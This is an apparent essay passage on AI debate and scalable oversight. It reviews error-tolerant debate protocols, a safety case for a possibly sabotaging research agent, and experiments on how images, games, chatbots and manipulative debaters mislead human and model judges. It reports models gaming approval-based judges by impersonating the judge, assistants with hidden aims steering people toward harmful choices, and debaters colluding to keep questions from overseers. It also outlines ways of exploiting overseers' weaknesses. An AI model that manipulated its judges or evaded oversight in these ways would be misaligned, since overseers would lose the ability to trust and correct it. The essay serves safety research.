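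The small experiment in the 2018 debate paper gives an example. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two programs saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. One program had to be honest and the other had to lie. The honest one won on 88.9% of images, so debate made the judge far more accurate. (This was when the liar had to name a digit in advance. When it could change its story, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.)

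The judge's mistakes on random pixels had been scattered fairly evenly, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The rules probably caused this pattern, because they let the programs reveal only bright pixels. An honest program couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. A judge can therefore become much more accurate on average and still have a few weaknesses that a liar can exploit repeatedly.

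### Letting the opponent overrule some of the judge's answers

Geoffrey Irving later joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way for debate to tolerate judges who are sometimes systematically wrong. He assumes that judges don't make too many errors, but that nobody knows where the errors are. If μ is a distribution over questions and ε is a small number, the assumption is

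P(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

In his version, Alice tries to show that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may mark some questions in advance and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes, as long as the marked questions make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

To see why this might help, imagine a million equally likely questions and an ε of 0.1%. The judge is wrong on at most 1,000 of them, and Bob can mark up to 1,000. If Alice is lying and relies on the judge's mistakes, Bob can mark the questions the judge got wrong and correct the answers. If she is honest, she needs an argument that survives whichever 1,000 questions Bob marks. An argument that depends on a single question fails because Bob will mark that question, but one that goes by the majority of 3,000 questions can survive, since at least 2,000 answers would still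 favor her.

Irving states that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He is less sure about realistic debaters, who could mark only sets of questions they can describe efficiently, but his intuition is that something meaningful will still hold.

The harder problem is deciding which questions to count. If μ covers the questions people normally ask, a debate about one unusual contract might involve only 500 of the million. The judge could be wrong about all 500 and still meet the assumption. Bob could also mark all 500, so an honest Alice could never win. Wei Dai made a similar objection in the comments, imagining a debate about whether a particular program ever stops running, with a judge who can always tell. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs,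 so Bob could overrule all of them. Irving's reply didn't address this.

Alternatively, μ could cover the questions that reach the judge once the debaters are trained. Bob could then mark only 0.1% of those, which gives honest arguments a much better chance. But training pulls debates toward questions on which the judge can be misled. That makes it harder to believe the protocol's main assumption, that the judge is wrong on only 0.1% of the questions that reach it. The first choice of μ may instead make the protocol useless for unusual questions.

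Bob also can't list every question he wants to mark, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to reject the judge's answer. Developers can test Cliff on random questions to make sure he isn't rejecting too many. In a sample of 5,000, he would reject about five at the 0.1% limit and about 50 at a rate of 1%. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate started, and Irving didn't know how to let him do this gradually.

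Dai also asked how anyone would choose ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes compare judges with larger or more expert teams who take more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how cautious the system can be while still making progress, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

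Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too simple. A tired judge's mistakes are fairly random, while a manipulated judge errs in the direction the manipulator wants. This distinction matters less than it seems in Irving's protocol, because Bob can choose the worst possible set of errors. But manipulation can also increase the number of errors, and the protocol offers no guarantee once the judge's error rate exceeds ε.

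### How the UK safety case deals with imperfect judges

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate. They must show that it has learned to debate well, that debating well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, that it will keep doing so once deployed, and that the few remaining errors can't together cause a disaster.

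The second step depends on the judges. A model trained to imitate people would judge the debates, so developers have to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model doesn't add many of its own. They could run trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the answers. But judges who do well in mathematics might do worse elsewhere, and people may have biases that nobody has noticed. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to prove, and they aren't sure how many errors would be acceptable.

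One proposal tries to limit the damage that errors can do by running the agent in a sealed data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which developers reset everything. The argument assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, about two are bad, so the argument holds only if sabotage would take considerably more than two.

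Before anyone uses the agent's research paper, a version of the model debates it several times, and developers accept the paper only if it passes every time. Like a majority vote, this protects against chance errors but much less against systematic ones, since a claim that exploits the judge's bias in the first debate will probably exploit it in the others.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even with better techniques, their sketch covers only uses where a few bad actions can't cause a catastrophe, and they don't expect that to be true of the most dangerous systems.

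### What the newer proofs assume about the judge

Much of the recent theory addresses a different problem, in which a liar can make an argument so long and complicated that neither debater can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a protocol that avoids this problem when the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the individual claims. The paper leaves systematic errors by the judge to future work.

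*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) improves on this result by letting Bob object when an argument is too fragile. Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a claim because 66 of them do. If most of them don't, at most 49 support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the answer, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she relies on an argument this fragile.

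Each paper may need its own argument, so the debate can go down several levels. If Bob has a one in four chance of following a lie at each of five levels, he catches it about once in 1,024 debates, and he would need about 4,700 debates for a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Checking everything would mean checking 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question. They also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions.

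But they count the judge's answer to the final claim as correct by definition. If the judge makes systematic errors, Alice can put her lies where the judge will accept them, and Bob won't catch her however many times he tries. And if the judge wrongly rejected just one in 1,024 of the true claims that Bob picked, even an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of the 4,700 debates.

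Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the rival because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. In one of their protocols, a single AI system first commits to all the human answers that its result depends on, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from changing them later. It then proves that the result follows from those answers, and a person checks a random sample of them. If more than 0.1% of the answers are false, a sample of 2,000 will miss all the false ones at most 13.5% of the time. Repeating the procedure makes a miss less likely.

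This works only if the result would stay the same when a small share of the human answers were wrong. The result could then also tolerate a few systematic errors, as long as those errors and the AI system's own false answers together stayed within that share. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That won't remove a bias that people share and that persists however the question is worded. Chen and colleagues also leave open which real tasks are robust enough.

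A judge who reaches the right verdict may still have been manipulated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with accurate claims while using the choice and presentation of those claims to influence what else the judge learns. In the protocol they study, a debater states a series of probabilities, and the judge overlooks small inaccuracies. The debater can therefore shade every figure slightly in the same direction without risking a loss, and the information this conveys about an unrelated matter can grow steadily with each round.

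The opponent has little reason to object to any single figure, since none is wrong enough for the objection to win the debate. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This limits how much a debater can mislead the judge unchallenged, but it gives the judge more work. It is also aimed at one way of slanting a debate and wouldn't catch all of them.

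### Does debate only restate the problem?

The commenter who doubted the philosophy student's rulebook had a similar doubt about debate. A debater's best move is to convince the judge by whatever means work, which is the problem debate was meant to solve. Telling judges to reward the most useful true statement doesn't change the incentive, because a debater who can manipulate the judge can also manipulate how the judge applies the instruction. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the related point that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in some debates.

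Supporters of debate can reply that the opponent has the same means of persuasion and a strong reason to expose any trick. This is a good reply when a trick takes time to work and the judge can check the accusation. If one debater, Alice, misquotes a contract, her opponent Bob can point to the clause. If she flatters the judge in ten statements, Bob can point this out after the second.

Relying on a rival AI to expose manipulation works poorly when a statement corrupts the judge at once. The rival then gets no chance to answer, and if it has the same trick, whoever speaks first wins. Irving and colleagues note that developers might notice if an agent suddenly started winning whenever it went first, unless the first successful attack had already let the system escape their control.

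The reply also fails when the judge has a bias that favors a particular false answer. Debaters in this scheme choose which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one. Suppose the judge still prefers the false answer 70% of the time after hearing the best arguments on each side. If debaters who give the same answer each win half the time, a debater's chances of winning are as follows.

| Debater's own answer | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
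|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 30% |
| False | 70% | 50% |

The false answer is the better choice whatever the opponent does. Training would therefore push both debaters toward it, and neither would have a reason to expose the other. Giving both sides the same means of persuasion cancels out the tricks that work equally well for truth and falsehood. But it doesn't give truth an advantage, so the reply still depends on the original claim that lies are harder to defend.

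Even when truth has an advantage, the opponent has to stay good at exposing lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, until one starts lying again and wins for a while. The two AIs might also stop competing. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* would add to amplification a rival that predicts which subquestions the model will answer badly, so that a person can check those. It warns that if the model and its rival had goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching the person.

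Debate therefore improves on a single persuasive AI system when the judge can follow a refutation and hasn't been compromised before hearing it. Christiano, who helped to invent debate, doesn't think it removes the need to control what the judge reads. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he writes that giving people arbitrary complex inputs is likely to lead to bad behavior, even if the debaters play perfectly. He would restrict the judge to a set of inputs small enough to handle reasonably, and thinks further security measures might still be needed. Dai's objection that restricted overseers lose much of what they know would then apply to judges too, though perhaps less severely, as the one-pixel game suggests.

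## How easily can a crafted input mislead a person?

Developers must set stricter limits on what an overseer reads if attacks can be simple or easy to find. Christiano suspects that a careful person could face 100 million random questions without encountering an attack. Dai expects human judgment to have far more weak points than this suggests, because machine learning systems have so many. The closest evidence comes from experiments with altered pictures, simple games and conversations with AI, none of which involved an overseer doing the job that amplification would require.

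### Whether people fail the way machine learning systems do

An image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, can be right about almost every ordinary photograph and still mistake a panda for a gibbon after a change too small for a person to see. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Classifiers also do badly on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of either problem. If an AI system gives people great power very quickly, for example, their values may no longer apply to their situation, or may give essentially random answers. Even an AI that is sincerely trying to find out what someone likes could end up searching for things that person would wrongly approve of, such as a new addiction or a persuasive but false moral argument.

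Dai used to think of human failures as like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning made him suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, and badly all around it. If so, an attacker may only have to take someone slightly beyond the inputs they are used to, rather than search for a rare one that causes a failure.

He also thinks attackers have an advantage. An AI can easily learn to manipulate people, because it can check whether the target has accepted the view it was pushing. An AI that defends people has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and it isn't clear how to define the difference.

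One researcher replied that the comparison is weaker than it seems because people can stop and reason explicitly, which should help them notice when something is wrong. This kind of reasoning has worked in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they classify correctly. Dai partly agreed. He thinks intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but that both are sometimes wrong in the same direction, and that one can be confident enough to override the other. He expects this check to work against other people much of the time, with cults and conspiracy theories among the exceptions, but doubts it would work against a more powerful search.

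Another researcher accepted that some inputs make people behave badly but asked what else comparing people to software adds, since the available remedies are so different. The point about remedies is fair, but the comparison also yields a testable prediction. If human judgment is as brittle as a classifier's, a computer search should be able to find small changes to familiar inputs that reliably mislead people.

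Someone may be misled by an input at first and see the mistake an hour later, which is too late if the attacker needs only one approval. The first experiments with altered pictures found a difference of this kind between quick and slow judgments. A third commenter overlooked this delay in arguing that nobody can solve the problem if people can never recognize the inputs that mislead them, and that people are already immune if they can.

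### Pictures altered to change what people see

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They added a stage to each classifier that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does. Then 38 people saw pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two answers.

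With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the alterations weren't just adding noise, the researchers also applied them upside down, and 22 of the 35 people did worse with the upright alterations than with the flipped ones. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the answer favored by the alteration more often than chance would predict. This bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

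The alterations generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that slower processing in the brain may make people much more robust, or that people may still be highly vulnerable to attacks that can't be found using these classifiers, because the classifiers lack that slower processing. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and any failed attempt to attack a careful reader leaves the same uncertainty.

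Other results suggest that people and classifiers have little in common in how they interpret adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with classifiers was weak and varied a lot from person to person. The agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. It fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which images they used and which answers people could choose from.

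Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for a weaker effect with many more people and no time limit. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed an omelet. They chose the version that the classifiers predicted more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points. When the alterations changed each color value by no more than 2 levels out of 255, people's choices in one experiment followed the alterations 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a classifier that had not been used to design them.

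A two-point bias would rarely matter with a single overseer, but a majority vote can magnify it. If each of 1,001 independent voters has a 52% chance of choosing what the attacker wants, the majority will choose it about 90% of the time. This happens only when voters have almost nothing else to go on and would otherwise split almost evenly. If 80% of them would otherwise get the answer right, losing two points makes practically no difference. An attacker who can influence the question can therefore look for one that would closely divide the voters.

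*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found a much larger effect by designing alterations with classifiers trained to resist small changes. In the study, 119 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest size of alteration in the main comparison, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers altered pictures to make people see a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

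These alterations were not tiny. Spread evenly over the 150,528 color values in a picture, they would change each one by about 8% of its range. People may not have been making a mistake, because a frog with enough dog-like detail added may look more like a dog than a frog. Elsayed and colleagues could rule this out for most of their pictures, since people with unlimited time still saw the original animal. The 2023 experiments show that someone can change what people see more efficiently than most researchers had assumed. Because they didn't include a comparable check with unlimited time, they don't show that a careful person would stay fooled.

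These results do show that a failed search for misleading inputs can give false reassurance. Alterations of the same size designed with ordinary classifiers hardly affected people, so a researcher who had tried only those would have concluded that human vision was safe. Researchers found the weakness when they had a better model of the person. An attacker who stole a copy of the system that imitates the overseer would have an even better one.

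In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modeled how individuals read ambiguous handwritten digits, using 116,715 judgments from 246 people. A model adjusted to one person predicted that person's answers about 5% more accurately than a model of the whole group. The researchers then collected 500 judgments from each of 18 people in the laboratory and made images intended to look like one digit to one member of a pair and a different digit to the other.

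When the pictures were tailored, the share for which the two people in a pair saw different digits, each one of the two intended, rose by about 3%. Among those pictures, the share in which each person saw the digit meant for them rose by about 12%. These gains are small, but 500 judgments about digits give far less information than the record of an overseer's work that developers would collect for training.

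All of these attacks need a whole picture. A low-bandwidth overseer, who might see six gray pixels at a time, could never receive one. But experiments with much simpler inputs show that restricting what people see doesn't rule out every kind of influence.

### Games that steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learned to steer people without practicing on them. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of people playing simple games. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated person until it could steer the simulation toward chosen targets. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

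In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times, and each choice either earned a reward or didn't. An adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. By timing them so that people tended to find the rewards on one square and miss those on the other, it got 157 people to choose its preferred square 70% of the time. The adversary needed a good model of people to do this. One trained against a standard mathematical model of learning got only 58% when tested on a simulated person.

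The second game tested self-control. People had to press a key for 90% of the symbols they saw and hold back for the rest. When the adversary chose the order of the symbols, 139 people made an average of 11.7 mistakes in 350 attempts, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary could change only the order.

The third game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to hand over. The amount tripled, and the adversary decided what share to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than when repayments were random. Another adversary, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between its earnings and those of 155 people, so the same method can also steer people toward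 good results.

The trust game is some evidence against the idea that a small enough set of inputs is safe. The adversary could choose among five repayments in each of ten rounds, which makes about 10 million possible sequences. That is a tenth of the 100 million questions that Christiano feels fairly safe about, and it was still enough to influence people's choices. But his estimate concerns inputs that make a person stop cooperating, and trusting a partner too much is only an ordinary mistake. The adversary also had ten rounds to build trust, an opportunity it would lose if a fresh copy of the overseer answered each question.

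An attacker may not need a machine to find this kind of influence. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program that won an international competition based on the game with two options and 25 rewards on each. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The winning program was based on the psychological idea that people are drawn to regular patterns. It rewarded people in a pattern that continued only while they stayed with the preferred option.

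The 262 people who played against it chose that option 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate the trained adversary achieved in 2020. The average effect was very large, at 1.16 standard deviations. By comparison, a recent review cited by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues put the average effect of "nudges" (subtle attempts to influence people's decisions) at 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures.

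But individuals differed widely, and some showed hardly any bias. People also had little reason to be careful. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the others found 24.6, a difference of only 3.4 cents at one cent per reward. They didn't know that a program was trying to influence them, whereas an overseer could watch for manipulation and would have more at stake. A 70% preference between two options of equal value is also a much weaker effect than approving a false answer nearly every time.

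### Advice from an AI with a hidden aim

Conversation gives an attacker more ways to influence someone than rewards and symbols do. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three AI assistants about imaginary decisions. Some people considered purchases and others emotional problems, such as personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated all four before and after the conversation.

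One assistant tried to help, another had a hidden instruction to push people toward a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The table gives the share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option and the share of people who mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

| Assistant | Harmful switch, financial | Harmful switch, emotional | Noticed a motive, financial | Noticed a motive, emotional |
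|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

(The financial figures in the paper's results and abstract don't match. The abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. The effect is large either way.)

In the emotional cases, a hidden aim led to about 30 more harmful switches per 100 cases. Adding tactics didn't increase the harm, but in the financial cases it more than doubled the share of people who noticed something wrong. Between 76% and 87% of people described the manipulative assistants as helpful. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

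This experiment is much closer to an attack on an overseer than the picture experiments are, because one conversation changed what people decided and most of them didn't seem to realize why. But the assistant was their only source of advice, and the decisions had no real consequences. A rival AI or a colleague with nothing to gain might have made a large difference. Even without either, the assistants did not cause a harmful switch in more than half of the emotional cases.

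An attacker may be able to mislead people by changing only the explanations for an AI system's recommendations. In another set of experiments, researchers modeled how people combine the recommendations with the explanations, then altered the explanations to push people toward particular decisions. This worked on several kinds of task, and people often noticed nothing unusual.

### Political arguments from chatbots

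Studies of political persuasion are far larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

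Model size was not the main factor in persuasiveness. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), developers can train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. An attacker therefore doesn't need a leading company's best system to match its persuasiveness, at least on political questions.

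LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information were the most convincing, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Training an AI to win people's approval could therefore favor making more claims than people have time to check, although a rival AI could at least point out the false ones.

Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that more than 2,000 American voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot that favored Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. People moved further on a less familiar issue, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Support among skeptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued in favor, according to PsyPost's *AI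 can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

About a third of the initial effect remained more than a month later. If that held for the likely Trump voters, their shift of 3.9 points would have shrunk to about 1.3. This fading would be somewhat reassuring in an election campaign, but less so in training, because developers may use an overseer's judgment within minutes and the model keeps what it learned from that judgment.

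We also can't tell from an average whether anyone was vulnerable to a real attack. A shift of 3.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 4 points, or that 8% of people moved by 49 points and the rest didn't move at all. The second result would be much more worrying, because if the overseer were among the 8%, the same argument might work on every copy of the overseer. To find out, researchers would have to try many arguments on the same person and see whether any of them worked nearly every time.

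### What attackers could do that researchers can't

Ethics limits what researchers can test on people. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions, excluded people who might be especially vulnerable to distress, and told everyone afterward what the assistants had been doing. A researcher could hardly make credible threats against volunteers or try to turn them permanently against their employer. Yet threats are among the attacks that HCH researchers worry about most, so experiments like these are unlikely to find the most serious weaknesses, even ones that are easy to exploit.

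Attackers could also make many more attempts on a copy of a person than on the person. If each message had an independent 4% chance of corrupting a particular overseer, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 98% chance of finding one that worked. A real person would become suspicious long before the hundredth attempt, but a copy that starts fresh each time would not remember the earlier ones.

Overseers would have some advantages over the volunteers in these experiments. Developers can choose someone unusually careful, explain what to expect, and allow hours for a judgment that a volunteer makes in seconds. The picture experiments suggest that more time helps against at least some attacks. A briefing may also help, but we can't tell how much from experiments on people who didn't know that anyone was trying to manipulate them.

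## Do human judges hold up when AI systems try to mislead them?

In most persuasion experiments, people hear from one AI system and nobody warns them about it. Supporters of debate expect that adding an opposing AI will make a large difference. Researchers have tested debate on several hundred human judges, and in one of the two largest recent studies, debate corrected many more mistaken beliefs than it created. But none of these judges faced a debater that had trained for a long time to beat them.

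### What models learn when they train on approval alone

The alternative to debate is to train a system directly on its judge's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that this can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The study's evaluators were short of time, though, and a more patient overseer might have done better.

Two studies from 2026 used a model as the judge instead of a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems similar to those in a school competition. A weaker model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. The judge stayed the same throughout training, so the model had a long time to find the judge's weaknesses.

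The model's accuracy improved at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Among other tricks, it learned to add text in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. Nearly all of its solutions contained such text by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Tricks learned on one judge can work on others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained to get high scores from a judge that reasons before deciding learned to write adversarial answers. These answers also scored well with a stronger judge and on Arena-Hard, a widely used test scored by a model. An attacker could therefore practice on one judge to mislead another, though these judges were all models and people might react differently.

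### People who check an answer they have already seen

An overseer might hope to catch a misleading answer by looking up the facts. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. People first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was, then saw an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

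People with the list chose the correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have done at least as well as the average participant, who spent about 16 hours on research.

The research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answers, though by less when the answer was wrong. Many treated the lack of any contradiction as evidence that the answer was correct. The guiding questions weren't much help either. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

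GPT-4 wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and it had no opponent. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, which was closer to debate, 192 people talked to a weaker model, and half of them also read a short argument for each of the two answers. The model alone scored 75%. People who only talked to it scored 69%, and those who also read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. One argument per side was evidently not enough to make people more accurate than the model they were checking.

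Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an influential study in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model, which suggests they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works well with an honest model, but it offers no protection against one that gives false answers to the questions people can't check.

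### Debates that corrected mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested full debates on people who already had an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, covering ten areas of science and technology. People chose the statement they believed, read a debate, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the opposing sides, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

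One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The debater defending the false statement also had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could point to Concorde.

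Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. The improvement was largest among people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft didn't exist. Of these 45 people, nine were right before the debate and 20 were right afterward, which is still slightly fewer than the half expected from guessing.

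Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement half of the time and for the false one otherwise. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Giving the adviser an opponent therefore seems to matter, since a single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate.

The main result probably overstates the benefit of debate. In two further experiments, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy before the discussion rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Across all 324 people who read and judged a debate this way, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of about 10 points is useful, but these judges would still be wrong about two times in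 five.

Model judges gave much less consistent results. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement when no one had tried to plant a false belief in the models.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

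GPT-5.2 improved significantly, so the paper's title is a little too sweeping. Gemma, a very small model, lost nearly all its ability to tell true from false. Claude Sonnet 4's decline may be due to chance. Most of the larger models already had the relevant knowledge and little room to improve, and even after the debates they were far more accurate than the people. Still, the results are a problem for any plan to train a model to stand in for human judges, because a debate that helps a person may make the model less accurate.

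Discussion can also make groups of identical models less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and had them discuss it in threes. When the copies had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they didn't have to agree, outnumbered copies gave up their answer more often if they had been given a true belief than if they had been given a false one. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. The overseers in an amplified group would all be copies, so they may perform more like the groups of identical models.

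### Debates in which one side used a manipulative style

The debaters in that study argued as well as they could, but nobody had told them to exploit the judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side exploits them. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges read only the debate, which had three turns per side, and then decided who was guilty.

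For each story, the researchers wrote an ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used one of four manipulative styles: building everything around an early impression, using faulty logic, using professional-sounding jargon, or writing at unnecessary length. The manipulating side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus for a correct answer.

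The manipulation moved verdicts toward the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won over 66.9% of judges when using a manipulative style, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The 8.6-point shift is half of that difference. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but with about 75 judges per style, none was statistically significant by itself.

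The result is less clear when these figures are compared with the ordinary debates. The first speaker won 70.8% of those, so manipulation by the first speaker didn't increase its share, while manipulation by the second speaker reduced that share by 21 points. Such tricks may mostly help whichever side is behind. But only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

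Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two. The difference could be entirely due to the mysteries where it spoke first being easier.

Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side responsible. Almost half of those who read an ordinary debate also thought they had noticed biased arguing. Neither confidence nor experience of judging debates predicted accuracy.

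People who identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit, because the manipulating side was right about half of the time. This complicates debate, since a judge who learns that one side is using a trick has not necessarily learned anything about the answer. Penalizing tricks in training could still be worthwhile, because it would discourage both sides from using them.

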